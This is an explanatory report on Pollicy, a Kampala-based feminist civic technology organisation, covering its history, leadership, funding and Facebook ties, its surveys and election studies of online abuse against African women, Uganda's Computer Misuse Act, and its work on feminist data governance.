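# Pollicy: a Ugandan feminist organisation for data and technology policy

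## What Pollicy is, who runs it and who funds it

Pollicy is a feminist civic technology organisation in Kampala, Uganda. Civic technology means digital tools and data that help citizens deal with, question or influence public bodies. Neema Iyer, an artist and technologist, founded the organisation in 2016. Its name combines "polling" and "policy". Its staff study how African women fare online and in the data that governments and companies hold, and they campaign on data and AI policy across Africa. They also run a data festival, publish educational games and take on fellows.

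Much of the research concerns online gender-based violence, which is harm that people suffer through the internet or mobile phones because of their gender or sexuality. It includes stalking, sexual harassment and sharing intimate images without consent. The policy work is mostly about data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, hold, share and use data, and who answers for misuse. Such rules are meant for cases like that of SafeBoda, a motorcycle-taxi app in Uganda that passed its customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses to CleverTap, an American company, without the customers' knowledge. An investigation by Uganda's National Information Technology Authority established what SafeBoda had disclosed. *Afrofeminist Data Futures* (Iyer, Chair and Achieng, 2021) cites the episode as one example of companies profiting from Africans' data without consent.

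The word "Afrofeminist" recurs in Pollicy's titles. Afrofeminism is feminist thought that builds its theories from the varied experience of African women and opposes patriarchy, racism and colonial power together. Pollicy's Afrofeminism draws on the Ugandan scholar Sylvia Tamale, particularly her 2020 book *Decolonization and Afro-Feminism*. Iyer and colleagues take from Tamale the claim that patriarchy and colonialism shape how people generate, analyse and interpret data, so a dataset can reproduce existing social exclusions. They also draw from her the rule that, because African women are experts on their own lives, researchers should treat personal accounts and indigenous knowledge as evidence and stop ranking them below statistics.

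### From public services to feminist research

Pollicy began with a more businesslike purpose, and an older version of its website introduced it as "a technology consulting and development firm" that would improve government services. According to the site, most African governments cannot plan well because they lack data, even basic records of births and deaths, and also lack the money, analysts and habits needed to use the data they have. Pollicy's solution was to think of "government as a business, citizens as customers and data as business intelligence". This statement of purpose did not mention women or feminism, although the same site already listed a study of feminist movements and a data course for women politicians among recent projects.

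The first projects dealt with open data, which anyone may reuse, and data literacy, the ability to read and use data. According to Pollicy's history, it started two networking programmes, Data Club and Data Ladies, in 2018 and moved from a co-working space into its own offices. A year later its staff had tripled to more than 15. In *What Keeps a Community Alive?*, a Pollicy toolkit from November 2026, Iyer recalls that the team adopted the motto "build with, not for" in 2018. She dates the founding to 2017, but Pollicy's other accounts give 2016.

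Pollicy turned towards feminist research in about 2019. That year, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of organisations that work on internet rights, accepted a Pollicy proposal for its Feminist Internet Research Network, which was funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). Pollicy's project dealt with online gender-based violence and led to a survey of 3,306 women in five African countries. *Afrofeminist Data Futures* came out in 2021, followed by papers on AI.

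In an April 2026 zine, Pollicy says it has moved from building data literacy to shaping "how data is governed, used, and resisted". That is a fair account of the change in emphasis, but the current executive director still describes the mission as the original one of improving government service delivery. Pollicy first thought governments served citizens badly because of a lack of data, and it now also asks whom the data leaves out and who profits from it.

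### Leadership

Iyer has a master's degree in public health from Emory University in Atlanta and had worked on large mobile and digital projects across Africa, according to *Neema Iyer*, a Goethe-Institut profile from her time as director. She later held a practitioner fellowship at Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab and, from 2022, a senior fellowship in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser. She co-wrote and illustrated *Afrofeminist Data Futures*.

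Neema Iyer, the founder, no longer runs Pollicy. The executive director is Irene Mwendwa, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Irene Mwendwa*, a profile online in July 2026. Mwendwa is a lawyer by training who works mainly on digital inclusion, elections and technology, and she previously managed Pollicy's programme for feminist movement building and advocacy. The handover was under way by May 2023, the date of a grant recorded in the Hewlett Foundation's *For Executive Transition And Risk Mitigation*. The Internet Governance Forum's *Neema Iyer* listed Iyer as founder and adviser in June 2025, and she still writes for Pollicy, as the toolkit of November 2026 shows. The history page on Pollicy's website still calls Iyer the executive director.

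In an interview for the International Forum for Democratic Studies' *Forum Q&A*, Mwendwa said her priorities include getting public servants to use gender data. Gender data includes sex-disaggregated data, which is collected and reported separately for men and women, but also takes account of the stereotypes and social factors that bias how people gather and read it. Outside national statistics offices, she said, government agencies mostly work with whatever general data they receive. To illustrate the harm, she said that campaigners who make election posters with image generators get pictures of women in the crowd, as voters, but never as candidates or election officials. She argued that first-time voters who see only such posters are less likely to think seriously about supporting a woman. She presented this as an observation, without a count of posters or a test of their effect on voters.

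### Festivals, games and other work

Pollicy's largest public event is DataFest, which began in Kampala in 2019 with a theme of data use in public and private decision-making. The 2021 edition had more than 30 sessions and a hackathon on air quality. The event has since become a continental meeting, DataFest Africa, and its themes have changed along with Pollicy's own focus. The 2023 slogan was "No gender equality without data equality", and the 2025 theme was "Reclaiming Our Data Futures". At the Nairobi edition in July 2023, 25 activists, legal scholars, academics and human rights defenders drew up Pollicy's *Afro Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023). The 2024 programme kept a feminist track but also had one on innovation and economic growth, with a "Tech-Garden" where innovators and academics discussed the future of data for good (Pollicy, 2025).

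Pollicy's games teach by having players make choices. Digital SafeTea is an interactive story about online threats and practical defences against them. In Choose Your Own Fake News, players play ordinary East Africans, decide what to do with misinformation and see how it spreads. Where Is My Data? is a card game about privacy and data protection. At the 2024 and 2025 festivals, Pollicy launched a data museum, a multisensory exhibition that presents data and AI from an Afrofeminist point of view.

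Pollicy has run fellowships since its first years to bring students and young professionals into civic technology, where they build their own data products. It kept many of the early fellows on as staff. Its main projects also include Fairwork, an international research network that scores gig-work platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. Fairwork relates to the rest of Pollicy's work because these platforms also govern people through data.

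It is hard to judge the scale of Pollicy's work from its totals. On its website, Pollicy claims over 100 projects, over 200 data events and close to 5,000 people trained, in a history whose last dated entry is from 2021. The same figure for projects appears in the 2026 zine. These totals are best read as round numbers for an organisation of modest size with a wide range of activities.

### Funding

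Pollicy relies largely on grants, and several foundations publish what they gave. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for advancing civic space, data governance, and pro-feminist internet policies* records the largest published sum, $150,000 in October 2023, with another $50,000 a year later. Core support funds the organisation itself and leaves it free to set priorities, whereas a project grant funds an agreed piece of work. The Hewlett Foundation's project grant, *For Support To A Project On Gender Data Governance In Africa*, paid for a study in which Pollicy and the feminist group My Data Rights Africa compared how Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia deal with gender data. The Internet Society Foundation, which supports work for an open internet, made a research grant almost as large as Ford's and a small additional one, recorded in its *DataFest Africa 2023*.

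| Funder | Amount (US$) | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Society Foundation | 199,421 | November 2021 to January 2023 | Research |
| Hewlett Foundation | 150,000 | 15 months from November 2022 | Gender data governance in four countries |
| Hewlett Foundation | 40,000 | 12 months from May 2023 | Change of executive director |
| Internet Society Foundation | 4,000 | July 2023 | DataFest Africa in Nairobi |
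| Ford Foundation | 200,000 | November 2023 to October 2025 | Core support for work in Kenya and Uganda |

These five grants total about $593,000 over four years, but Pollicy's income is higher. Hewlett has also given general operating support and paid for the relaunch of the Africa Data Governance Hub, an online community for people who work on the subject. Pollicy names Facebook, Mozilla, the Dutch development organisation Hivos, Omidyar Network and the German development agency GIZ among its funders and partners. With money from the European Union, GIZ coordinated an 18-month project to bring gender into the data policies of the African Union and its member states. Pollicy's *Infosheet Afro Feminist Data Governance Project* (2025) dates the project from August 2024 to February 2026.

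Pollicy has therefore had to work through a bad period for such grants. APC's *How our community is creating and sharing resources and capacity*, from October 2026, describes the past year as one of "severe global funding cuts". Pollicy is a member of APC, but the description covers APC's whole field. Private foundations supplied every sum in the table, and that income is less exposed to cuts in government aid than the money from GIZ and IDRC, which both spend public funds. The Ford grant and the GIZ project have both reached their end dates since October 2025. Pollicy kept publishing through 2026, which shows that it survived but not how large its budget was.

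### Facebook's money and the question of independence

Facebook paid for *Afrofeminist Data Futures*. Pollicy states on the project's web page that Facebook "generously supported and commissioned" the work, but does not give the amount. Iyer has sat on the Global Women's Safety Advisory Board of Meta, Facebook's parent company. A biography on the feminist internet site GenderIT, *Neema Iyer*, lists the seat during her Mozilla fellowship, and the Internet Governance Forum still listed it in June 2025.

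Technology fortunes fund much of the philanthropy in this field. Omidyar Network's money comes from eBay, and Hewlett's originally came from Hewlett-Packard. Facebook's position is different because Pollicy studies what happens to women on its platforms and makes recommendations about those platforms.

One worry is that a company that commissions research helps choose the question. The project studied how feminist movements could use data, in order to make recommendations on how technology companies share "non-commercial datasets". That is useful, but it is also comfortable for Facebook, because it takes the company's hold on the data as given and focuses on how the company might share it. Iyer and colleagues list four kinds of data that Facebook offers for free, and describe social media platforms as a possible central source for research on society. Their road map has eight headings, including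 data collaboratives, trust-building and funding for feminist research, but none concerns the advertising business for which Facebook gathers data. The activists who took part were aware of this kind of pressure, and listed "donor agendas" among the obstacles to using data.

Iyer's board seat raises a similar difficulty, because she was advising Meta on women's safety while working on a study of how well companies like Meta protect women. The Mozilla Foundation says her fellowship project covered, among other things, how social media sites handle complaints and redress for women in Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and Senegal. Another Mozilla fellow, Amber Sinha, led the project to completion at Pollicy, which puts some distance between Iyer and the findings.

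The Facebook-funded report nevertheless includes much that is unflattering to Facebook. It recounts how the political firm Cambridge Analytica misused data from millions of Facebook users to target voters in Nigeria and Kenya as well as the United States. Its passage on "digital colonialism" places Facebook among the Western companies that control much of Africa's digital infrastructure. Pollicy's writing elsewhere uses the term "data colonialism" for much the same view, that foreign companies' extraction of data from Africans repeats the pattern of colonial extraction. The report also calls on platforms to hire moderators who understand local languages and to fix their systems for reporting abuse.

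Those last demands are the best argument for taking the money and the seat. Only Meta can hire Meta's moderators, and a commissioned report or an advisory board puts the demand in front of people who can act on it. There is also a practical reason, since the report describes feminist organisations as chronically underfunded, and for many of them the alternative to corporate money may be no study at all. The argument would be stronger with an example of something Meta changed because Pollicy or Iyer asked.

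Pollicy says little on the subject. Its website says that its big funders and partners, Facebook first among them, "helped sharpen our idea of building a culture around data and technology", which both thanks them and acknowledges their influence. In its entry for the World Benchmarking Alliance's *POLLICY*, the organisation says it is important to criticise technologies from a feminist standpoint, and its current leader, Mwendwa, has done so without visible restraint. In her interview with the International Forum for Democratic Studies, she accused companies of "data extractivism" that does nothing for the communities the data comes from.

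Facebook is more likely to have influenced the choice of research question than to have paid for silence, which the evidence does not suggest. Any such influence would most affect the recommendations to companies in *Afrofeminist Data Futures*. The earlier research on violence against women online came out of the network that IDRC funded, so the conflict of interest from Facebook's commission does not apply to it.

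## Surveys and platform studies of violence against women online

When Pollicy began to study online violence against women, there were few figures on it for African countries. Uganda's 2016 household survey reported that 22% of women experienced domestic violence but had no data on online violence. Iyer, Nyamwire and Nabulega (2020), in *Alternate Realities, Alternate Internets*, tried to fill this gap by asking women in five African cities about their experiences. Two later studies looked directly at abuse in the replies and comments that politicians received on Twitter (now X) and Facebook during elections in Uganda and Kenya.

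### The five-city survey

Interviewers questioned 3,306 women face to face in Addis Ababa, Nairobi, Kampala, Dakar and Johannesburg. The women were aged 18 to 65, most of them under 35, and all used the internet at least once a week. The team also planned five focus groups of ten women and five in-depth interviews with women who said they had experienced online violence. It evidently did more than five interviews, because the quotations are attributed to 12 different interviewees.

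Of the women surveyed, 28.2% had experienced some form of online violence. The most common forms were sexual harassment (36%), offensive name-calling (33.2%) and stalking (26.7%), which included repeated unwanted contact and doxxing, the publication of someone's private details. Most incidents (71.2%) happened on Facebook. Pollicy's *Alternate realities, alternate internets*, a web page about the same study, also lists WhatsApp (27.4%) and Instagram (12.4%). In Ethiopia, much of the abuse took place on Telegram, where women often could not get their private details taken down.

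Most victims dealt with the abuse alone. About 66% blocked the attacker, and 12.2% stopped using a digital service. Only 12.4% reported the incident to the platform, fewer than the 14.5% who deleted or deactivated their own accounts. Among respondents in Uganda, 95% knew of no law or policy that protected them, as did 86% in Senegal. Some women who went to the police said officers had insulted them, laughed or told them to come back if things got worse.

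The interviews give examples of what survey percentages for "online violence" can include. Strangers told one Kenyan woman that she should not come out of her next taxi alive, and sent her pictures of weapons. She kept taking taxis, but wondered each time whether that ride would be her last. An Ethiopian student left her university after classmates gossiped about a fake Facebook account, and she attempted suicide.

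One Kenyan interviewee, a journalist, said that people who dislike a woman reporter's story respond with sexual insults to humiliate her. She had left Facebook because of it. Pollicy's later study of the Ugandan election describes a similar case, in which social media users accused a television station of political bias but aimed their insults and body shaming at one woman presenter. These accounts show how a journalist can lose part of her audience through abuse, since she may leave the platform where her readers are, but they don't measure how common such abuse is among journalists.

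### How far the survey numbers go

The survey used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach, so it cannot give a reliable rate for a whole population. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the bias could run either way, because victims may be more or less willing than other women to talk to an interviewer. Requiring weekly internet use introduced another bias by excluding any woman whom abuse had already driven offline.

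The survey also included no men, so it cannot show that women suffer more online abuse than men. The 71.2% figure does not show that Facebook is more dangerous than other platforms, because that would require knowing how many of the women used each platform, and how much.

The results on how platforms responded are much weaker than the headline figure because they rest on far fewer cases. If 28.2% of 3,306 women (about 932) had experienced online violence and 12.4% of those reported it to a platform, then about 116 women reported it, an average of 23 per country. Iyer and colleagues still give separate country results, in which platforms removed the content in up to 75% of reported cases in Senegal but left 57% unresolved in Uganda and 35% in South Africa. Even in a proper random sample, 23 cases would give the Ugandan figure a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so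 the results are too imprecise for ranking the countries. The finding that few victims complain to platforms is firmer because it is based on all 932 women.

The figures also contain some slips. The report gives its sample as "three thousand four hundred and six (3306)", while the web page has 3,406. The report also uses 28.2% for three different results: the women who had experienced violence, the women who had grown more worried about their safety over five years, and the complaints that platforms left unresolved. Pollicy's web page gives 26.8% for the last of these. These slips don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

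The larger problem is how the main result has been presented. The report's conclusion rounds 28.2% up to "around 1 in 3", though it is closer to two in seven. Three years later, Pollicy's own study of the Kenyan election cited the result as the share of African women living in the five countries who had experienced online violence, a generalisation the original report had ruled out.

Online abuse appears to have been common among women who regularly used the internet in these cities, and few victims seem to have got help. Iyer and colleagues cite an Amnesty International survey of 4,009 women, mostly in richer countries, in which 23% had experienced online abuse. This suggests the African figure is plausible, though the two surveys' questions were not identical.

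### Candidates in Uganda and Kenya

The election studies include men, so they are better evidence on whether abuse depends on gender. Pollicy carried out both with support from the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad.

Uganda held its January 2021 election under pandemic rules that restricted rallies and pushed campaigns online. *Amplified Abuse* (Kakande, Achieng and colleagues, 2021) followed 202 accounts over two months: 152 belonged to candidates, half of them women, and 50 to ministers, journalists and other prominent people. The team collected 298,571 replies on Twitter and 70,006 comments on Facebook.

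To classify the comments, the researchers held a workshop where women's and digital rights groups listed abusive words, including words from local languages. A sentiment analysis program then scored each comment as positive, neutral or negative. Research assistants read half of the data and sorted the abuse into six categories: sexual violence (comments about a person's gender, anatomy or sexual acts), hate speech, insults, satire, body shaming and trolling. The team then trained a machine-learning model on the hand-sorted half and used it to label the rest.

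For Kenya's August 2022 election, *Byte Bullies* (Kakande, Nyamwire and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method on 268 candidates' accounts, with a word list in English and Swahili and disinformation as an added category. The researchers also questioned 29 women politicians, 13 in interviews and 16 through an online form. The table combines the study's Facebook results with the Twitter figures in Pollicy's summary of it (2023). Each figure is the share of accounts that received a given form of abuse.

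| Form of abuse | Uganda, women | Uganda, men | Kenya Facebook, women | Kenya Facebook, men | Kenya Twitter, women | Kenya Twitter, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual violence | 18% | 8% | 25.7% | 1.3% | 43.1% | 1.5% |
| Insults and hate speech | 34% | 38% | 21.4% | 13.9% | 58.8% | 22.1% |
| Trolling | 50% | 41% | 45.7% | 27.8% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| Disinformation | – | – | 32.9% | 20.3% | 45.1% | 23.5% |
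| Body shaming | 14% | 11% | – | – | – | – |
| Satire | 27% | 43% | – | – | – | – |

In Uganda, women and men differed more in the kind of abuse they received than in the amount. Each sex's share of negative comments was roughly in line with its share of all comments. Men received 83.6% of all Twitter replies and 85.7% of the negative ones, while women received 72.6% of Facebook comments and 77% of the negative ones. Women got more sexual abuse, and men got more satire. But the numbers are small, and if the percentages refer to the 76 candidates of each sex, about 14 women and 6 men experienced sexual violence, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

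In Kenya, 18 of 70 women's Facebook accounts received sexual abuse, compared with 1 of 79 men's. On Twitter, 22 of 51 women's accounts did, compared with 1 of 68 men's. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Trolling on Twitter was almost equally common for both sexes. The sexual abuse figures are the best quantitative evidence in Pollicy's work that gender affects how people treat politicians online.

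Another Kenyan result is much less convincing. On the study's dashboard, Pollicy links abuse to defeat and reports that 75% of the women who lost experienced sexual harassment on Facebook. Since only 18 women's Facebook accounts received such abuse, this could be true only if no more than 24 of the 70 women lost. The figure more likely means that 75% of the women who received sexual abuse lost. That would not show a link, because most candidates in most elections lose. In Uganda, the researchers found no significant difference between winners and losers.

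All but two of the 29 Kenyan politicians had experienced online abuse, and ten said that some of it had continued offline. Seven had cut back on social media during the campaign, especially on announcing where they would be, for fear of physical attack. One described an ambush in which someone shot her driver in the hand. Another politician's husband beat and divorced her after seeing photoshopped sexual pictures of her. Four women identified their attackers and had them arrested, but the authorities never followed up the cases.

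### What word lists and classifiers miss

The sentiment program in the Ugandan study worked only in English. It classed 157,822 comments as neutral, but many of them were abuse in Ugandan languages, so the assistants had to go through the neutral comments again. Word lists can also miss abuse, because attackers deliberately misspell threats to get past filters and use harmless words in a hostile sense. The workshops helped by collecting such words from people who knew them, but a list that isn't updated will miss new insults.

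A bigger gap is that the counts leave out closed spaces. The Kenyan women politicians said that the harassment happened mainly in local WhatsApp and Facebook groups, but the researchers could collect only public replies and comments.

Other errors inflate the counts. In the Ugandan study, trolling covered all remaining negative comments. One example was "You've totally lost relevance", which a voter may reasonably write to a politician. In the Kenyan study, the words linked to disinformation included "corruption", "money" and "billions", but a comment that accuses a politician of corruption may be true, and its wording doesn't show whether it is. The figures for sexual abuse are more reliable than those for trolling or disinformation because a sexual insult is easier to recognise from the text alone.

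Kakande and colleagues calculated that they needed 336 Ugandan candidates, but found only 152 with active accounts and at least one comment. To get enough women, they included local councillors, some from rural areas, who attract less attention than candidates for parliament. Including them probably lowered the amount of abuse the study found against women, so the gap in sexual abuse between men and women of equal prominence may be wider than it measured.

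### The Computer Misuse Act and Stella Nyanzi

Uganda already had a law that seemed suited to dealing with online abuse. The Computer Misuse Act of 2011 made cyber harassment, cyberstalking and "offensive communication" crimes. Section 25 covered anyone who wilfully and repeatedly used electronic communication to disturb another person's "peace, quiet or right of privacy" with no legitimate purpose. The Act did not define what counted as disturbing someone or as a legitimate purpose.

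The best-known person to face these charges was Stella Nyanzi, an academic. Police arrested her in 2017 after she called President Yoweri Museveni "a pair of buttocks" on Facebook, and prosecutors charged her with cyber harassment and offensive communication. She was convicted in 2019 in a second case, about a poem she had posted on Facebook, though Iyer and colleagues treat the two cases as one. The High Court overturned the conviction in early 2020 because the trial court had lacked jurisdiction and had not given her a fair hearing. By then she had spent 16 months in prison.

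Iyer and colleagues argue from this that a vague law helps whoever controls the police and prosecutors. A woman in a Ugandan focus group said that when she and others reported harassment, the police told them they did not know which law applied, yet the same law had worked when the person insulted was the president. Uganda's law against pornography has had a similar effect. Iyer and colleagues cite a woman charged under it after someone shared her private images without her consent.

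One famous prosecution and a set of interviews do not show how often the authorities have used the Act on behalf of ordinary women. That would require a count of charges and complaints. The case also does not show that legislation is useless. One Ugandan interviewee wanted a separate act on digital rights, and Pollicy recommends police training and stronger laws against online harassment. The case supports narrowly defined offences, such as sharing intimate images without consent, over broad ones that depend on whether somebody felt disturbed.

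In 2022 parliament amended the Act to add new speech offences, including one for "malicious information". But in January 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down section 25, largely for the vagueness that Pollicy had criticised. Nyanzi went to prison for cyber harassment, which is an offence under section 24.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have found the same kind of abuse against women in politics as older ones. Pollicy's *The Cost of Candidacy* (2026) examines the 2025 elections in Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire, using more than 100,000 social media posts and focus groups of 36 women. Personal attacks and insults were the most common harmful content in every phase of monitoring in both countries, and they focused far more on women's bodies and private lives than on their policies. Pollicy concludes that this abuse is a structural condition of women's political life online.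 The monitoring supports the claim that the abuse persists throughout an election, but the reasons for it are a matter of interpretation.

Uganda voted again in January 2026, and researchers monitored more platforms than Pollicy had in 2021. House of Seshat, a group that studies online platforms in African elections, followed political conversations on X and TikTok for ten weeks and also monitored Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, according to The Independent (2026), a Ugandan news magazine. House of Seshat's *After the Ballots* describes these platforms as both battlegrounds and places where people take part in politics. The wider coverage matters because the Kenyan politicians had said that most of their harassment happened outside the public replies that Pollicy could collect.

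The abuse continued after the election. At a women's leadership conference held afterwards, Alice Alaso of the opposition Alliance for National Transformation spoke of "psychological warfare" against women in politics, including online harassment and threats that also affected their families, allAfrica's *Uganda* reported. Pollicy's 2021 monitoring ended about two weeks after polling day, so it would have missed most post-election abuse.

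The main change since the first studies is that AI can now make the fakes. Global Voices' *Women politicians face tech-facilitated violence in Uganda's 2026 elections* (2026) describes deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic videos, images or recordings of real people, alongside older forms of sexual abuse, such as a YouTuber's claim that a woman politician would have to have sex with a party boss before her party would take her back. The Women of Uganda Network (WOUGNET), a digital rights group, also sees a growing threat from deepfakes and describes coordinated attacks on women who defend human rights during elections.

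Pollicy's *The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation Targeting Women* (2026), which draws on monitoring in Uganda, Tanzania, Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, finds that deepfakes amplify existing patterns of abuse. The Kenyan interviews support this, since a photoshopped picture had already ended one politician's marriage by 2022. AI reduces the skill and time needed to make such a picture. It also makes the earlier way of counting abuse less adequate, because a program that classifies the words in comments cannot detect a sexual image or a fake video.

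## Interviews and workshops on feminist data in Africa

Pollicy's surveys and election studies produced figures on subjects for which few or none existed. In its interview projects, Pollicy examines why African feminists have so little data and what could happen to the people described in the data if feminists had more of it. The largest of these projects is *Afrofeminist Data Futures*, the report that Facebook commissioned and Pollicy published in March 2021.

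Iyer and colleagues first listed more than 120 feminist organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, using their own contacts, online searches and an advisory board of five feminist organisations. The board also commented on the study's design and suggested whom to interview. The study covered 20 countries, and the researchers sought out organisers ranging from individual activists to regional bodies with more than 20 staff. They interviewed 20 people in English, French and Portuguese, and used the answers to plan four online focus groups, two in English, one in French and one in Portuguese.

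### Three kinds of data

One focus group participant complained that telecoms companies tell activists who ask for figures by gender that they have none, even though people have to state whether they are a man or a woman when they register a SIM card. The participant suspected that the companies had the answers but had not coded them properly, or were not interested.

If a company added up its forms and published how many SIM cards belong to women and how many to men, it would have sex-disaggregated data. That count could mislead, because some families do not let women own phones. A woman may use a SIM card that her husband registered, and the company would count it as a man's. Researchers producing gender data would look for such cases and ask who uses each phone. To produce feminist data, they would also treat the women as co-producers of knowledge, who help decide what to ask and how to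 interpret the answers. The women might want the research to ask who reads their messages, which may matter more to them than whose name is on the SIM card.

These distinctions are useful because a government can publish separate figures for men and women and still misunderstand women's lives. Even these figures are often missing. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Data2X, an organisation that promotes gender data, which found that national databases in 15 African countries had separate figures for only 52% of the indicators relevant to gender. "Feminist data" is the hardest of the three terms to apply because it describes how researchers worked, which nobody can check from the dataset alone.

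### Obstacles to getting and using data

Some of the ten obstacles that Iyer and colleagues list lie within the organisations. One interviewee's group had collected its own data but could not process it because nobody there had research skills. Data scientists are expensive, and money for research may have to be taken from healthcare, shelter or counselling. Language is another barrier. One interviewee said that the World Health Organization and UN Women never publish their data on Tanzania in Swahili. Another said that Google searches on almost any subject in Angola lead to Brazilian sites.

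Poor connectivity keeps many women out of digital data. The gender gap in mobile internet use was 37% across sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 and 48% in Uganda, according to industry figures that Iyer and colleagues cite.

Those who hold data also create obstacles. One activist found the procedures for getting government data so slow that collecting new data was quicker. Companies charge prices that only other large companies can pay, and civil society groups withhold data from one another because they compete for the same donors. An academic who could not afford journals admitted to using illegal Russian download sites, calling them "our Robin Hood".

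Official figures are often out of date because the large household surveys that activists rely on take place only every four or five years, and donors usually fund them. Some interviewees also distrusted the figures. Police can report a fall in sexual assaults, for example, by sending women home without recording their complaints.

Donors still expect numbers. One interviewee objected that for a feminist, a single death from unsafe abortion is already an issue, whatever the total. That is a good reason to act on one case, but a health ministry still needs the total to divide its budget between causes of death.

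Interviews like these are good evidence of how activists reason and which obstacles they meet, but they cannot show how common each obstacle is or which matters most. For instance, Iyer and colleagues report that interviewees in English-speaking countries had better data skills than those in French- and Portuguese-speaking ones, but this comparison rests on only 20 interviews in a study of 20 countries. The team also found many participants through its own networks and held the focus groups online, so it was unlikely to hear from the rural women whom participants described as "untouched, unresearched". UN Women's *Assessment of the Gender Data and Capacity Gaps at the AUC* (2024) gives some outside support for the shortage of gender data, as it found continuing gaps in gender statistics at the African Union Commission, the union's secretariat.

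### Doubts about social media data

Every movement in the study used social media, and the research aimed partly to find out whether data from these platforms could make up for missing official statistics. Several participants doubted that it could. One said that social media companies were part of the systems that oppress black and brown women, and questioned whether these companies should be collecting data for feminists at all.

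A more technical objection is to shadowbanning, where a platform hides a user's posts without telling them. Iyer and colleagues report that it often affects queer people and sex workers, and that YouTube blocked a live discussion of online violence organised by Pollicy's partners. Shadowbanning also distorts research, because studies of what people see and share on a platform will underrepresent the groups whose posts it hides. This adds to a larger bias, since fewer than three in ten women in sub-Saharan Africa were online at the time.

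Consent is especially difficult with minors. A girl who wants contraceptives may need a guardian's permission in a community that forbids sex before marriage. Researchers who asked the guardian for consent to use her data could reveal that she wanted contraceptives.

### The paradox of exposure

One interviewee, from a trans movement, said the movement needed more data despite such risks, "for our existence to be enumerated or counted or be accepted in society". Where nobody has estimated how many gay, lesbian or trans people live in a country, a government can deny that there are any and provide nothing for them. An estimate would give activists evidence to take to a health ministry. But when another interviewee asked a donor to fund data collection for the trans community, the donor replied that it was not a priority.

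The same data could also expose trans people to harm. Counting them requires identifying them as trans, and the police or a hostile relative could use any record of this to find them. In *Data Feminism*, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein use the term "paradox of exposure" for the way being counted can help a group get services but also open it to surveillance. Iyer and colleagues cite allegations that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia intercept opponents' messages and track their phones, which led to arrests. The targets were politicians and bloggers, but a government could use the same tools against any group it wanted to find.

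How serious the conflict is depends on the data activists need. A national total contains no names and may be enough to persuade a ministry, but a clinic has to keep records of individual patients, which are much more dangerous if they leak. Even totals can identify people when the numbers are small. If a table shows one trans person in a village, the neighbours may guess who it is.

### Who would pay, and who would keep the data safe

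*Afrofeminist Data Futures* recommends that governments set up independent data centres that answer to citizens. The centres' data should be open, accessible and verifiable, and women should help design the centres. Iyer and colleagues also want feminist organisations to pool their data in "data collaboratives", which the organisations would govern themselves, so that small groups could use research they cannot afford to do. They ask funders and technology companies to pay for training across the movement, because skills taught to a single organisation are lost when its staff leave. They also want more money for feminist research.

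Iyer and colleagues give no costs for the data centres, and their interviews reveal problems with each possible source of funding. One interviewee said that the government could not run regular national surveys without donors. Others suspected governments of manipulating statistics, and a data centre that depended on a ministry's budget could face pressure to do the same. Donors have their own agendas, and technology companies have an interest in what researchers find. A mix of long-term funders, with a legal guarantee of independence, would be the safest arrangement, but it would take years to negotiate, and Iyer and colleagues class the data centres as a short-term measure.

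Safety is the harder problem. Letting anyone check the records in an open dataset protects statistics from political manipulation, but it can endanger persecuted groups because the police can see the records too. Pooling data makes a leak more damaging, and the data is only as safe as it is at the least secure organisation in the pool. One interviewee's organisation could afford to hire a digital security firm, but its partners could not. Another interviewee's organisation kept clients' names in locked cabinets.

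A safer design would leave names with the organisations that people already trust, or avoid recording names at all. Members would send only totals to the pool and withhold small ones. But this would lose some of the detail that feminist researchers most want. An interviewee in Angola had found no information on women with disabilities there. Each further breakdown, such as by region or age, produces smaller groups whose members are easier to identify. For some groups in some countries, it may be best to have no shared database. Iyer and colleagues leave such decisions to the organisations, which is reasonable, but they offer little guidance on how to make them.

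### The follow-up study and the manifesto

Three years later, *Unlocking the power in gender data* (Bobina, 2024) examined how governments manage data in Ghana, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire and Zambia. The study, which Pollicy carried out with My Data Rights Africa, included 12 interviews and four focus groups with participants such as policymakers, regulators, lawyers, journalists and company analysts.

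All four countries had data protection laws but had difficulty putting them into practice. A Zambian interviewee described a data breach at a mobile-money company, after which everyone involved felt they were "making up things as we go", because there were no procedures to follow. A Ghanaian interviewee had looked through several policies and found almost nothing on separating data by sex. The laws also mostly cover data that identifies a person directly, so anonymised and aggregated data fall outside them. For the trans movement in the earlier study, this means the law might not cover a published total, even if it made someone identifiable.

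Another objection to open data came from a Kenyan interviewee, who said foreign companies can build products from what African governments publish and sell them back to those governments. This complicates the case for open data centres even where nobody's safety is at risk.

Bobina says that its findings cannot be generalised to the continent, and that most participants knew little about gender data or data governance. Their unfamiliarity is informative because some of them make or enforce policy, but it also means that the argument relies more on published literature than on the interviews. Bobina treats gender as binary for the purposes of the paper, so it does little to settle how trans people should appear in data.

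Bobina proposes six "pillars" for governing data, including data literacy, respect for knowledge from women's own lives, and support for feminist movements. The most concrete is legal plurality, which would let people harmed by data systems seek redress through community justice as well as the courts. Community justice may be cheaper and more familiar, but it can enforce patriarchal rules. In the 2021 study, a participant recalled that rural women needed men's permission to attend a focus group on female genital mutilation.

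The *Afro Feminist Data Futures Manifesto*, written by 25 people at a two-day meeting in July 2023, makes ten declarations. It asks donors for flexible, lasting funds and demands "immediate punishment" for online abusers, which is risky given how Ugandan prosecutors had used the Computer Misuse Act. In the version Pollicy published, the third declaration says that "Data Sovereignty should be eliminated!" Data sovereignty usually means a state's or community's control over its own data. Yet the same declaration commits the signatories to lobbying governments for data centres in Africa. These aims are compatible only if African governments pay for the centres without controlling the data in them, and the manifesto does not explain how that would work. The manifesto shows what these 25 people agreed on, and a different group might have chosen other priorities.

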